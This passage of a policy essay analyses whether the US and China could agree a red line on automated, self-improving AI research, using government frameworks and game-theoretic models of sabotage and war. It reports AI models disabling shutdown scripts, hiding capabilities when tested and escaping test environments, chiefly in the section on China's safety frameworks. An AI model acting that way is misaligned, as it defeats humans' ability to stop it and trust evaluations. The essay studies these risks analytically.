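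But most of that evidence comes from American companies, and Chinese readers have reasons to distrust it. 虎嗅网's *号称人类造的最后一个AI 要来了，刷屏全网的RSI 是什么* (2026) ("The so-called last AI built by humans is coming: what is the RSI flooding the internet?") argues that warnings about self-improving AI serve the companies that issue them, since only the richest laboratories can afford the safety checks they recommend. It also points out that the companies calling for a slowdown are not slowing down themselves. Tang Jie acknowledges the risk to oversight, but in July he argued that frontier AI should be open to all and that security comes from openness, according to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026). His remedy would complicate any red line between two governments, because if Zhipu published a model that could do AI research by itself, anyone with enough chips could cross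 the line.

虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself"), an essay republished in July from a business newspaper, contains the Chinese proposal closest to a red line. It warns that people usually strengthen safeguards as a danger grows, and that self-improving AI could advance too fast for this to work. The proposal would ban unsupervised development of full self-improvement and require an international assessment of any experiments with it. It would also stop any single system from proposing, testing and approving its own changes. Ordinary AI research assistants would face no new limits, and AI that optimises towards a fixed goal would need only to run in isolation and keep logs. Zhipu's September project would probably count as fixed-goal AI, so a company that sees automated programming as a way to save money could accept these rules without giving up much of what it does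 now.

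## What governments do about loss of control

As far as outsiders can tell, neither the American nor the Chinese government has slowed automated AI research for fear of losing control of the results. Both have taken smaller steps. Chinese regulators have overseen three safety frameworks in three years, and in June 2026 the United States forced a company to withdraw its two most advanced models. Such steps require more of a government than speeches do, but it could have taken almost any of them for reasons unrelated to losing control of AI.

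### China's safety frameworks

China's main document on loss of control is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2024 and has revised every September since. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), the Cyberspace Administration guided the work on version 2.0, and the contributors came from government-linked institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Version 2.0 is therefore probably closer to a consensus of China's technical establishment than to one ministry's opinion.

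Its account of loss of control has become more concrete each year. In 2024 the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0 they added that this might follow a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. (They also used "loss of control" for terrorists getting hold of knowledge about nuclear and biological weapons, which is a different problem.)

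Version 2.0 recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations" it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control", presumably meaning an automatic cut-off and a single command that stops the system. Both measures are sensible, but they work only if the AI hasn't found a way to disable them.

TC260 seems to have noticed the problem by the time it wrote version 3.0, which it released on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 released"). A box in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that received a shutdown command and kept working by editing or disabling the shutdown script. Other models realised that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Others broke out of a test environment into real outside systems, which sounds a lot like what OpenAI's agents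 did at Hugging Face. The framework says such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety tests, and lists it next to hallucination among the flaws of today's models. Together with the preface's warning about recursive self-improvement, this describes the danger much better than most politicians in either country have.

The same document calls innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. Its only commitment on catastrophic risks is to study norms that everyone might accept.

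None of this is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said on state television that version 3.0 is guidance, but that regulators can measure companies against it (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), "AI safety governance, upgraded again!"). Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expect China to turn guidance into binding rules much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards that version would need. The standards that have since taken effect include rules on labelling AI-generated content, which help with fake videos but do not address models that disable their off switch.

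Sheehan and Singer say political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and that Beijing puts development ahead of risk in both practice and rhetoric. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as the Cyberspace Administration's way of keeping its influence through TC260. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises November 2026 reports of planned standards, as yet without a timetable, that would cover AI from development onwards.

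I think the frameworks are still better evidence of real concern than Xi's speeches. Sheehan and Singer point out that the Cyberspace Administration released version 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, though it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. The document's main readers are Chinese officials and engineers, and telling them about shutdown scripts has little propaganda value.

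### Tests, institutes and emergency plans

A state that worries about losing control of AI needs people who can tell when it is happening. China started with little capacity for this but is building more. After the release of Framework 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, admitted that gaps in regular professional testing of models' safety guardrails urgently needed filling, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Framework 3.0 focuses on").

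The industry ministry's research academy, CAICT, runs a safety benchmark whose history shows that the academy's plans may not be a reliable guide to what it does. An early version included topics such as "appeal for power", but ChinAI found that the May 2025 update reported only how often models hallucinate. In February 2026 the academy added a category for deception and loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Publishing the results would be better evidence of its interest in these risks than adding the category.

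Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, at the Paris summit in February 2025. The title of Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggests that the initiative came largely from scholars. IT之家 reported that CAICT and other institutions presented a set of company safety commitments at the association's Shanghai meeting that July, adding frontier risks to an earlier pledge. Geopolitechs expects a new international AI organisation to replace the association as China's main body for AI safety governance. If it does, that would suggest Beijing valued the association more for representing China abroad than for checking Chinese models.

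The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than the association. Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* describes the laboratory's framework of "yellow lines" and "red lines", which are its own limits, not warnings to another state. A yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and beyond a red line developers should suspend development or deployment. In a July 2025 technical report, the laboratory applied the framework to several dangers, including uncontrolled AI research, and found that no model had crossed even the yellow line for that danger. So a state-backed Chinese laboratory has already written that AI research could become dangerous enough to stop. But the laboratory can't make Zhipu or Alibaba stop, and Lee thinks China's frontier-risk community has far less authority than its security and industrial ministries.

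Emergency planning is more widespread. In September 2025, Chinese authorities issued guidelines on responding to AI incidents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covers these guidelines and a revision of the Cybersecurity Law that gave AI developers no new binding duties. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and list "operational loss of control" as a risk. A TC260 report on agents also proposes limits on their autonomy and ways for people to intervene, but according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, it mostly addresses near-term problems such as leaked data.

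All this fits a government that expects agents to misbehave and expects to catch them. A major state-affiliated think tank took a similar view in late 2025. It acknowledged the risk of loss of control but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). That ranking is optimistic on the first of the five questions, whether the leap will come soon, and it predates the incidents of 2026.

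### Ninety per cent by 2030

While TC260 was writing about runaway AI, the State Council was promoting wider use of AI. Its AI+ initiative aims for the adoption of AI agents and new intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Local officials have their own reasons to build computing centres and show results.

The target shows confidence in ordinary AI, since a government that expected AI agents to turn on it would be unlikely to set one like this. But it is little evidence of what Beijing thinks of an AI that designs its successor. Officials may reasonably believe that the agents that book trains and write invoices are not the ones that might escape. The target could still make control harder later, because switching off a system is much more disruptive once 90% of the economy relies on it.

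The two policies also come from different parts of the state. Lee says the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of State Security favor control, while the planning commission and the industry ministry favor speed, but warns that the camps overlap. A safety framework and an adoption target may therefore reflect the beliefs of two different sets of officials.

China's treatment of open models is harder to reconcile with a fear of losing control. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them, and one-click control is of little use. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and that its makers can't repair every copy. Yet according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 without visible scrutiny by the state. Developers do talk to regulators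 informally, so there may have been scrutiny in private.

Beijing has since moved somewhat towards restricting access to Chinese models. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the best ones, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* carried headlines about new AI export controls in October, with the comment that they are not the end of open weights. Limits on foreign access protect China's advantage and make hacking tools scarcer, but they don't stop a model from escaping from a data centre in China.

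### Washington looks before release

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which recounts these events, concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

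This was a strong intervention by an administration that had promised to stay out of the industry's way, and it cost an American company 19 days of sales of its best products. ChinaTalk traces the new regime to fears about the damage hackers could do with Anthropic's Mythos. Export controls fit that worry, since they are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. On this reading, Washington feared what people might do with the models, which implies that the models would follow instructions.

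Officials with early access could also test whether a model resists shutdown or deceives its testers. It is hard to know whether they run such tests because, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

For a red line on automated research, the timing of an inspection matters more than its motive. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months before selling it, and the model would help build its successor during that time. An inspection 30 days before release may therefore come after the dangerous work is done. China has the same gap because its binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, cover services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside a company. Version 3.0 includes guidance for research and development, but companies don't have to follow it.

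### Companies that stopped

OpenAI itself made the clearest pauses of 2026. In August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, OpenAI ran its frontier training without live internet access and added a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

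OpenAI gave up research time in a fierce race because of something its own AI had done. This is stronger evidence of concern than anything either government has done, but it is evidence only of OpenAI's concern. The pauses ended once engineers had improved the containment, as one would expect from people who think control is difficult but can still be achieved in time. Chinese companies have taken milder precautions. Concordia AI's headlines mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and new limits that Kimi's makers have placed on using it for hacking.

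### The armed forces

Military rules on AI mostly concern the decision to fire. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In June 2026, Trump signed a further memorandum on AI in national security, which the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree lists among that month's legal developments.

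The People's Liberation Army has published less that suggests restraint. Lee finds little sign of anyone arguing for restraint in its public doctrine. The 2019 defence white paper made "intelligentization", the spread of AI through the armed forces, a formal objective.

At UN talks in 2018, Chinese diplomats defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features. Such a weapon is lethal, operates without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target, and can learn on its own in ways that exceed human expectations. A system that cannot be stopped and learns in this way comes close to what AI safety researchers fear. But a weapon must have all five features to count, and no sensible military would want one, so China gives up almost nothing by opposing it. In September 2026 Sun Lei, one of China's envoys to the UN, urged caution with military AI, mainly to avoid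 miscalculation and an arms race.

American and Chinese officers have their own good reasons to want weapons that obey them, so their rules would be much the same even if they had never considered an intelligence explosion.

### Inferring belief from conduct

An observer learns little about a state's beliefs from seeing it press on with automated research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer initially thinks the state is equally likely to be confident of keeping control or frightened of both losing control and coming second. If a confident state would press on 95% of the time and a frightened one 85% of the time, then on seeing the state press on, the observer should raise the estimated chance that it is confident only from 50% to 53%.

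Suppose the state halts its own automated research for six months while its rival carries on. If a confident state would do that 2% of the time and a frightened one 15%, an observer who sees the halt should raise the estimated chance that the state is frightened to 88%. But even a frightened state would usually not halt, so observers will seldom get such strong evidence.

| Act | State that thinks control is easy | State that fears losing control and falling behind | Taken so far? |
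|---|---|---|---|
| Press on with AI research | Yes, for growth and power | Yes, because the rival might win | Both |
| Publish voluntary safety guidance | Yes, it is cheap | Yes, it is cheap | Both |
| Restrict foreigners' access to top models | Yes, to keep an advantage | Yes, for the same reason | Both, in 2026 |
| Delay a release to check for hacking skills | Yes, if it fears misuse | Yes | United States |
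| Halt its own automated research while the rival continues | Very unlikely | Occasionally | Neither, publicly |
| Give the rival its best control techniques | Unlikely, as it sees little need | Perhaps, if it fears the rival's accidents more than its power | Neither, publicly |

The American withdrawal of Anthropic's models is the closest either state has come to accepting a delay that hurts its own interests. It was short, affected one company, and concerned who could use the models, so it belongs in the fourth row, not the fifth. Lee notes that neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow anything down at their September summit.

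Sharing control techniques with a rival would suggest that a state feared an accident in the rival's laboratory more than it feared the rival's power.

Secret acts would be the best evidence of what a government believes, because they aren't meant to influence outsiders. If Beijing had quietly told a laboratory to keep people in charge of its training runs, that would reveal more than three published frameworks. But foreigners would probably not find out. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a confident estimate of how much computing power China has. Even China specialists disagree about what Beijing will do, and its reasons are harder to judge. ChinaTalk's own contributors put the chance that Beijing would keep its first Mythos-level model inside the state at anywhere from 10% to 45%.

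It is also possible that neither government has a settled belief. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that China's government had raised the subject but hadn't made up its mind. The American administration could be undecided too, since it has mocked predictions of doom and then pulled two models off the market.

Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a breakthrough model can be used to help build its successor. If Congress made this law, it would supply some of the missing evidence that the American government fears losing control of AI. The rule would restrict work inside laboratories and delay American companies, and Chinese companies could use that time. Even then, analysts in Beijing would have to work out whether Congress acted because it feared AI or because it feared voters who dislike AI companies.

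## Models and experiments on red lines between states that disagree

Outsiders can't tell from a government's conduct how much it fears losing control of AI, but they can work out whether a red line would hold at each level of fear. A made-up example with two states and simple arithmetic shows why the line is secure when both governments are frightened and fragile when only one is. Published research on technology races, the causes of war and shared catastrophes covers some of what the example leaves out.

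### A builder and a watcher

One state, the builder, can start fully automated AI research or hold back. Its rival, the watcher, has declared this research a red line. If the builder crosses the line, the watcher notices and can either sabotage the project, which always works, or let it continue. A project that continues either escapes control or gives the builder a powerful AI that obeys it. Each state has its own estimate, p, of the probability of escape. The payoffs are purely illustrative:

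| Outcome | Builder | Watcher |
|---|---|---|
| The builder holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The project succeeds under control | +40 | −20 |
| The project escapes control | −100 | −100 |
| The watcher sabotages the project | −10 | −30 |

Sabotage is expensive for the watcher mainly because the builder might retaliate.

If the watcher does nothing, it expects to lose 100p + 20(1 − p), or 20 + 80p, where p is the probability it assigns to escape. It loses 30 if it sabotages the project, so it acts when p is above 0.125. It may attack even if it thinks escape is quite unlikely, because it would lose much more from escape than from sabotage.

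If nobody threatens it, the builder expects to get 40(1 − p) − 100p, or 40 − 140p, from crossing the line. This is negative when p is above about 0.29, so a builder that is frightened enough holds back even without a threat.

When p is between 0.125 and 0.29, the two states can agree about the danger and still clash. If both put p at 0.2, the watcher expects to lose 36 by doing nothing and would rather lose 30 by sabotaging the project, while the builder expects to gain 12 by going ahead. They differ because only the builder benefits if the project works. A shared-danger red line therefore requires both states to believe in the danger and the builder to think it outweighs what it hopes to win.

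The threat of sabotage can sometimes deter a builder that isn't frightened enough to stop by itself. If the builder thinks sabotage has probability s, its expected payoff from crossing the red line is (1 − s)(40 − 140p) − 10s, so it holds back when s is above (40 − 140p)/(50 − 140p). This threshold is higher for a state that is more confident in its own engineers. It is about 79% when p is 0.02 and about 55% when p is 0.2.

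These thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. If the watcher could stop the project only with missiles, and using them reduced its payoff by 60, it would act only when p was above 0.5. If sabotage reduced the builder's payoff by 40, perhaps because it destroyed a data centre, a 48% chance of sabotage would deter even the builder with p of 0.02. Harsher sabotage deters better, but it probably also invites harsher retaliation, which makes the watcher more reluctant to use it.

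### Four pairings

Suppose a control optimist puts p at 0.02 and a control pessimist puts it at 0.4. There are four ways to pair them:

| Builder | Watcher | Builder's expected payoff if nobody stops it | Watcher's expected payoff if it does nothing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | Pessimist | −16 | −52 | The builder holds back, and the watcher would act if it didn't |
| Pessimist | Optimist | −16 | −21.6 | The builder holds back, though the watcher wouldn't act |
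| Optimist | Pessimist | +37.2 | −52 | The builder holds back only if it believes the threat |
| Optimist | Optimist | +37.2 | −21.6 | The builder crosses and the watcher puts up with it |

If both states are pessimistic about controlling advanced AI, their red line is based on a danger they share. They hardly need to threaten sabotage to enforce it, although the threat might be useful in case either government changes.

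The United States and China both build AI and watch each other, but the table treats each state as only a builder or only a watcher. A pessimistic builder facing an optimistic watcher therefore also looks safe in the table. In practice, the optimist would start its own project, and the pessimist would have to decide whether to sabotage it.

An attack is most likely when an optimist is building and a pessimist is watching. If the builder believes the watcher's threat, it holds back and both get zero. If it doesn't, it crosses the red line, the watcher attacks, and they lose 10 and 30. Both would have been better off if the builder had held back, and it would have done so if it had known the watcher would attack.

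Two optimists have no red line, which is fine if they are right. But if the true probability of escape is 0.4, the project has an expected loss of 16 for the builder and 52 for the watcher, and neither sees a reason to stop it. Official statements suggest that Washington and Beijing are closer to two optimists than to two pessimists, since officials on both sides who acknowledge the danger mostly talk as though control methods can be ready in time.

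### How an optimist reads a threat

Two optimists could still have a different kind of red line, based on the builder's intentions. Suppose the watcher would lose 35 instead of 20 if the builder succeeded, because it expects the builder to use its AI to dominate other countries. The watcher's expected loss from doing nothing is then 35 + 65p, which is more than the 30 it would lose by attacking. This is true even when p is zero, so the watcher attacks even if it is certain that the AI would obey its makers.

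The line still holds in this case, but only because the watcher fears the builder's dominance, so it is no longer based on a shared danger. Better safety methods wouldn't remove the threat of attack. Suppose new evidence lowered a frightened watcher's p from 0.4 to 0.05. A watcher that loses 20 from the builder's success would then expect to lose 24 by doing nothing, and would call off the attack. A watcher that loses 35 would still expect to lose about 38, and would attack anyway.

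An optimistic builder that receives a threat has to guess what the watcher fears. Suppose the builder initially sees a 20% chance that the watcher fears escape enough to act and, independently, a 30% chance that the watcher fears the builder's dominance because it would lose 35 from the builder's success. Either fear is enough to produce a threat. If only watchers willing to attack make threats, the builder should raise its estimates to 68% for fear of dominance and 45% for fear of escape. A builder that thought no competent government could seriously fear escape would attribute the threat entirely to fear of its dominance. Supporters of MAIM give both reasons for sabotage at once, which makes it easier for a builder to interpret a threat this way.

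Mistakes about the other side's beliefs can cause an attack even when each state's threats are sincere. For example, a builder with p of 0.02 might face a watcher with p of 0.4. The builder thinks there is a 60% chance that the watcher is frightened enough to attack, and a 90% chance that a frightened watcher would go through with it. It therefore puts the chance of sabotage at 54%, and goes ahead because only a chance of 79% or more would deter it. If it had known that the watcher was frightened, it would have put the chance at 90% and held back.

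The watcher can also mistakenly assume that the builder privately shares its estimate of 0.4. On that estimate, crossing makes sense only if success is worth more than about 67 to the builder, because a 60% chance of gaining 67 roughly offsets a 40% chance of losing 100. When the builder crosses, the watcher concludes that the builder must want something enormous, presumably dominance. In fact the builder values success at 40 and thinks a loss is less likely than the watcher does. The watcher will then probably also raise its estimate of how much the builder's success would harm it, and evidence that the AI is safe may no longer reassure it.

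Real intelligence agencies would also struggle to tell whether a rival had crossed the red line. A watcher loses 30 by sabotaging its rival whether or not its suspicion is correct, so a watcher with p of 0.4 should attack if it thinks the chance of a crossing is above about 58%. The same ambiguous satellite pictures could alarm a watcher that thinks its rival is reckless, but not one that thinks its rival is scared. A builder that feared its own AI might be attacked for a project it would never have started, just because it had kept that fear secret.

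### What a race does to caution

The model has so far assumed that if one builder holds back, nobody builds. But a government in a race may expect its rival to build regardless, as JD Vance worried when an interviewer asked him about a pause. If the rival is certain to build, with the same chance of escape, holding back yields −20 − 80p, while building first still yields 40 − 140p. Building first is then better at any p below 1. Even a government that thought escape 90% likely would build, because disaster would be just as likely if it held back, and building would give it a 10% chance of winning.

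Being able to sabotage the rival could make this frightened government less dangerous. If stopping the rival lowers its payoff by 30, it prefers sabotage to racing when p is above 0.5. Below that, it still prefers to race, provided its own project is safe from sabotage by the rival.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analysed a race to build AI in which teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

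When two teams are this hostile, μ is 1 and nobody knows how skilled any team is, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams are less hostile, and each regards the other's success as half as good as its own, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero, because winning is no longer worth the extra danger.

If the two bitter enemies know their own skill, or each other's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team may cut corners to compensate if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it sees a rival close behind. This complicates verifying a red line, because inspectors who check that nobody has crossed it will probably also learn how close each side is.

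Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this depends on how much luck the race involves. In their version, the state that performs better is more likely to win but can still lose. They call the effect of a lead on the odds "decisiveness", or m. A state wins with probability e^(mk)/(e^(mk) + e^(mk′)), where k is its own performance, k′ is its rival's, and e here is the mathematical constant. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning. When m is very high, a state with even a tiny lead is almost certain to win.

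When luck matters a lot, states gain little by sacrificing safety, so they are more careful. Openness can also help, because states that discover a large gap between them compete less. But when a small lead decides the race, openness does harm if states discover that they are close. In one example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, with high enmity, knowing each other's capabilities made the race safer below m of about 6 and more dangerous above it. They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s, in which the United States built rapidly because it overestimated the Soviet arsenal.

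Their paper also considers races in which the loser's project can cause a disaster too. This could well be true of AI, since the model in second place might escape before anyone has won. States then have less reason to be careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets some of the benefit. When nobody knows their capabilities and enmity is 0.9, states choose 45% less safety if the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's than if only the winner's matter. This holds as long as they weren't already taking every precaution.

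Being behind sometimes makes a state careful, though having a lead may not. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that when the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one isn't very capable, the state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

In both *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) and the 2023 model, the competitors know how dangerous it is to cut corners but are uncertain about skill. Take the 2013 race between two bitter enemies, where neither knows anyone's skill. Now suppose one team thinks precautions are pointless because its AI will obey it anyway, so it cuts its safety level to zero. The other team still believes the danger is real, but it is now much more likely to lose, so it has less to gain from making its own AI safe. Its best choice is to cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.33. If it is right about the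 danger, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 93%.

### Why they might not strike a bargain

Sabotage wastes money and risks war, so both states should prefer a deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why countries fight instead of finding a deal, given that fighting is always wasteful. In one of his examples, two states are arguing over $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning it in a war, and a war costs each of them $20. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

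The same puzzle arises with the builder and the watcher. An optimistic builder that thinks there is a 50% chance of sabotage expects to gain 13.6 by crossing. A pessimistic watcher would then attack and lose 30. If the watcher could instead give the builder something worth 20 for holding back, such as relief from export controls on chips, both would be better off by their own estimates. They don't need to agree about p to make this trade, and their disagreement helps make it possible, because the watcher values restraint more than the builder does.

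According to Fearon, a main reason rational states miss such deals is that they have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it. The builder would exaggerate its confidence in its engineers to get a larger payment for restraint. The watcher would exaggerate its readiness to attack, and offering a payment might make that threat look like a bluff. Each knows the other has reasons to exaggerate, so neither can expect to be believed just because it states its real beliefs.

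The other reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal. The builder could accept the payment and continue in secret. Or it could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave the watcher alone, but once it had built superintelligence, nobody could force it to keep the promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both reasons to AI and argues that they create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before a state builds superintelligence. It puts more weight on the inability to commit, which would remain even if each side knew exactly what the other believed.

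That problem is much worse if the watching state fears that the builder will use an obedient AI to dominate it, because success in making the AI obedient would allow the builder to break its promises. A watching state that fears only that the AI will escape control can let the builder proceed once the AI is safe.

### Can confidence on both sides cause a fight?

The builder's optimism and the watcher's pessimism look at first like what political scientists call mutual optimism, a familiar cause of war in which two countries fight because each expects to do well. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* that rational leaders couldn't go to war for this reason, because each would learn from the other's willingness to fight.

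They explain it with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. Each then says whether they want to bet on having the higher number. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and it costs each a small fee. Someone who ignores what the other player is thinking would bet with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob bets only with a 4 or higher, Alice shouldn't bet with a 4, since she could at best tie. Bob can work this out too, so neither bets with a 4. Then neither should bet with a 5, because the other player will have at least a 5. That leaves only a 6, which would guarantee a tie and a wasted fee, so nobody bets.

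Leaders considering war should reason the same way. An enemy willing to fight has probably seen something encouraging, so leaders should lower their own expectations. Fey and Ramsay proved that rational leaders who started with the same beliefs never fight out of mutual optimism alone, provided that war requires both sides to stand firm, either side can choose a settlement instead, and both can see that war is coming. The result holds even when leaders have some common human failings, such as ignoring bad news. Fey and Ramsay illustrate the main result with a hotline. If both sides know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer the other will accept.

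Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this proof unrealistically lets each side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the standard model of crisis bargaining, which they defend, one state offers a share of some prize to a dissatisfied rival, which can accept or go to war. Suppose the rival has a 75% chance of winning if it is strong and a 25% chance if it is weak, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A strong rival will then accept no less than 65% of the prize, and a weak one no less than 15%. The first state can always avoid war by offering 65%, but it offers only 15% unless it thinks the rival is more than about 71% likely to be strong. A strong rival rejects the 15% offer and goes to war.

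In that example, war happens only when the first state is optimistic and the rival has good reason to be optimistic too. Slantchev and Tarar also tested the hotline idea by letting a satisfied state keep negotiating whenever its rival chose war. The satisfied state then never made concessions, because it could prevent the war just by continuing to talk. They considered this absurd, since a real rival would eventually tire of talking and attack.

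Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, answered that if either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. So mutual optimism isn't a general explanation of war, even if the two go together in the simplest version of the standard model. Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Both pairs of researchers accept that private information can lead to war when one state risks making an offer that its rival might refuse.

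A red line on AI research fits neither account perfectly. As in the 2007 proof, either side can prevent an attack, because the builder can hold back and the watcher can tolerate the project. But the proof also assumes that the settlement is the same whichever side chooses it. Here, the world stays as it is if the builder gives way, but the builder gets its AI if the watcher does. Each therefore has a reason to wait for the other to back down, and a builder that backs down can't make the watcher compensate it for the AI it gave up. Slantchev and Tarar are the better guide on this point, because a call on the hotline doesn't oblige anyone to call off a cyberattack.

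The dice game is still useful for thinking about how each state's beliefs should respond to the other's behaviour. A watcher that sees a rival cross the line despite serious threats should ask whether the rival's engineers know something reassuring, and a builder that receives a serious threat should ask whether the watcher's laboratories have seen something frightening. If both did this, their estimates of p would move closer together before either attacked. But a state can learn about AI from its rival's behaviour only if it thinks the rival is reasoning from evidence, rather than bluffing or acting out of greed.

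### Different evidence or different assumptions

The 2007 proof also assumes that both sides started with the same beliefs and disagree only because they have seen different things. Fearon discusses other reasons leaders might disagree about who would win a war. Nationalism may carry them away, or the world may be so complicated that competent analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. He uses a strict definition of rationality, under which only private information is a rational cause of disagreement, but he finds the effect of complexity entirely plausible.

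Sharing evidence can resolve a disagreement that comes from private information. Suppose both states start with p at 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. The builder then runs a secret test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the AI is controllable, which lowers its p to about 0.06. The watcher sees an incident in its own laboratory that is four times as likely if such AI tends to escape, which raises its p to 0.5. The builder now wants to go ahead, and the watcher wants to stop it. If they shared their evidence, the two findings would cancel out and both states would return to 0.2.

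They would then agree that p is 0.2, but the watcher would still attack and the builder would still want to cross, because 0.2 is between their thresholds. The builder would be easier to deter, however, since a threat would need to be only about 55% likely to be carried out, compared with about 76% when the builder put p at 0.06.

Now suppose they start with different values of p, 0.02 and 0.4, and see the same evidence. An encouraging test of the same strength reduces the watcher's p from 0.4 to about 0.14, still just high enough for it to be willing to attack. A second, independent test would reduce p to 0.04. So shared evidence can settle this kind of disagreement too, if there is enough of it and both sides agree on what it means.

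Bad news would also bring them closer to agreeing on what to do. If an AI escaped, and such an escape were ten times as likely when AI is hard to control as when it isn't, the optimistic builder's p would rise from 0.02 to about 0.17. It would still want to cross the line, but a 62% chance of sabotage would be enough to deter it, down from 79%.

The problem is harder when the two sides disagree about what a test shows. If the watcher thinks a dangerous AI would recognise the test and behave well until it ended, a good result is almost as likely from a dangerous AI as from a safe one, so it barely changes the watcher's p. The builder might take the same result as strong reassurance. The watcher's concern would have some basis, since TC260's latest framework already describes models that detected that they were being tested and hid their capabilities.

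Political scientists disagree about how models of war should treat differences in starting beliefs. Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defended a model in which two countries begin with different beliefs about who would win. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that with such differences, mutual optimism can again lead to war, but they object that the approach doesn't explain where the differences come from. A theorist who is free to assume any starting beliefs can explain any war. In the case of AI, however, the differences are easy to observe and fairly easy to explain. Nobody has tried to control a superintelligence, so people have to extrapolate from present systems, other technologies or abstract arguments, which lead to different conclusions.

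Governments would therefore need to find out why they disagree before deciding how to respond. If Chinese officials are optimistic because they haven't seen the evidence American laboratories have, a confidential briefing might change their minds. If they have read the same reports but trust engineers more, another briefing probably won't change their minds much, and it would be more useful to ask them in advance which test results would worry them.

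### When nobody knows where the danger begins

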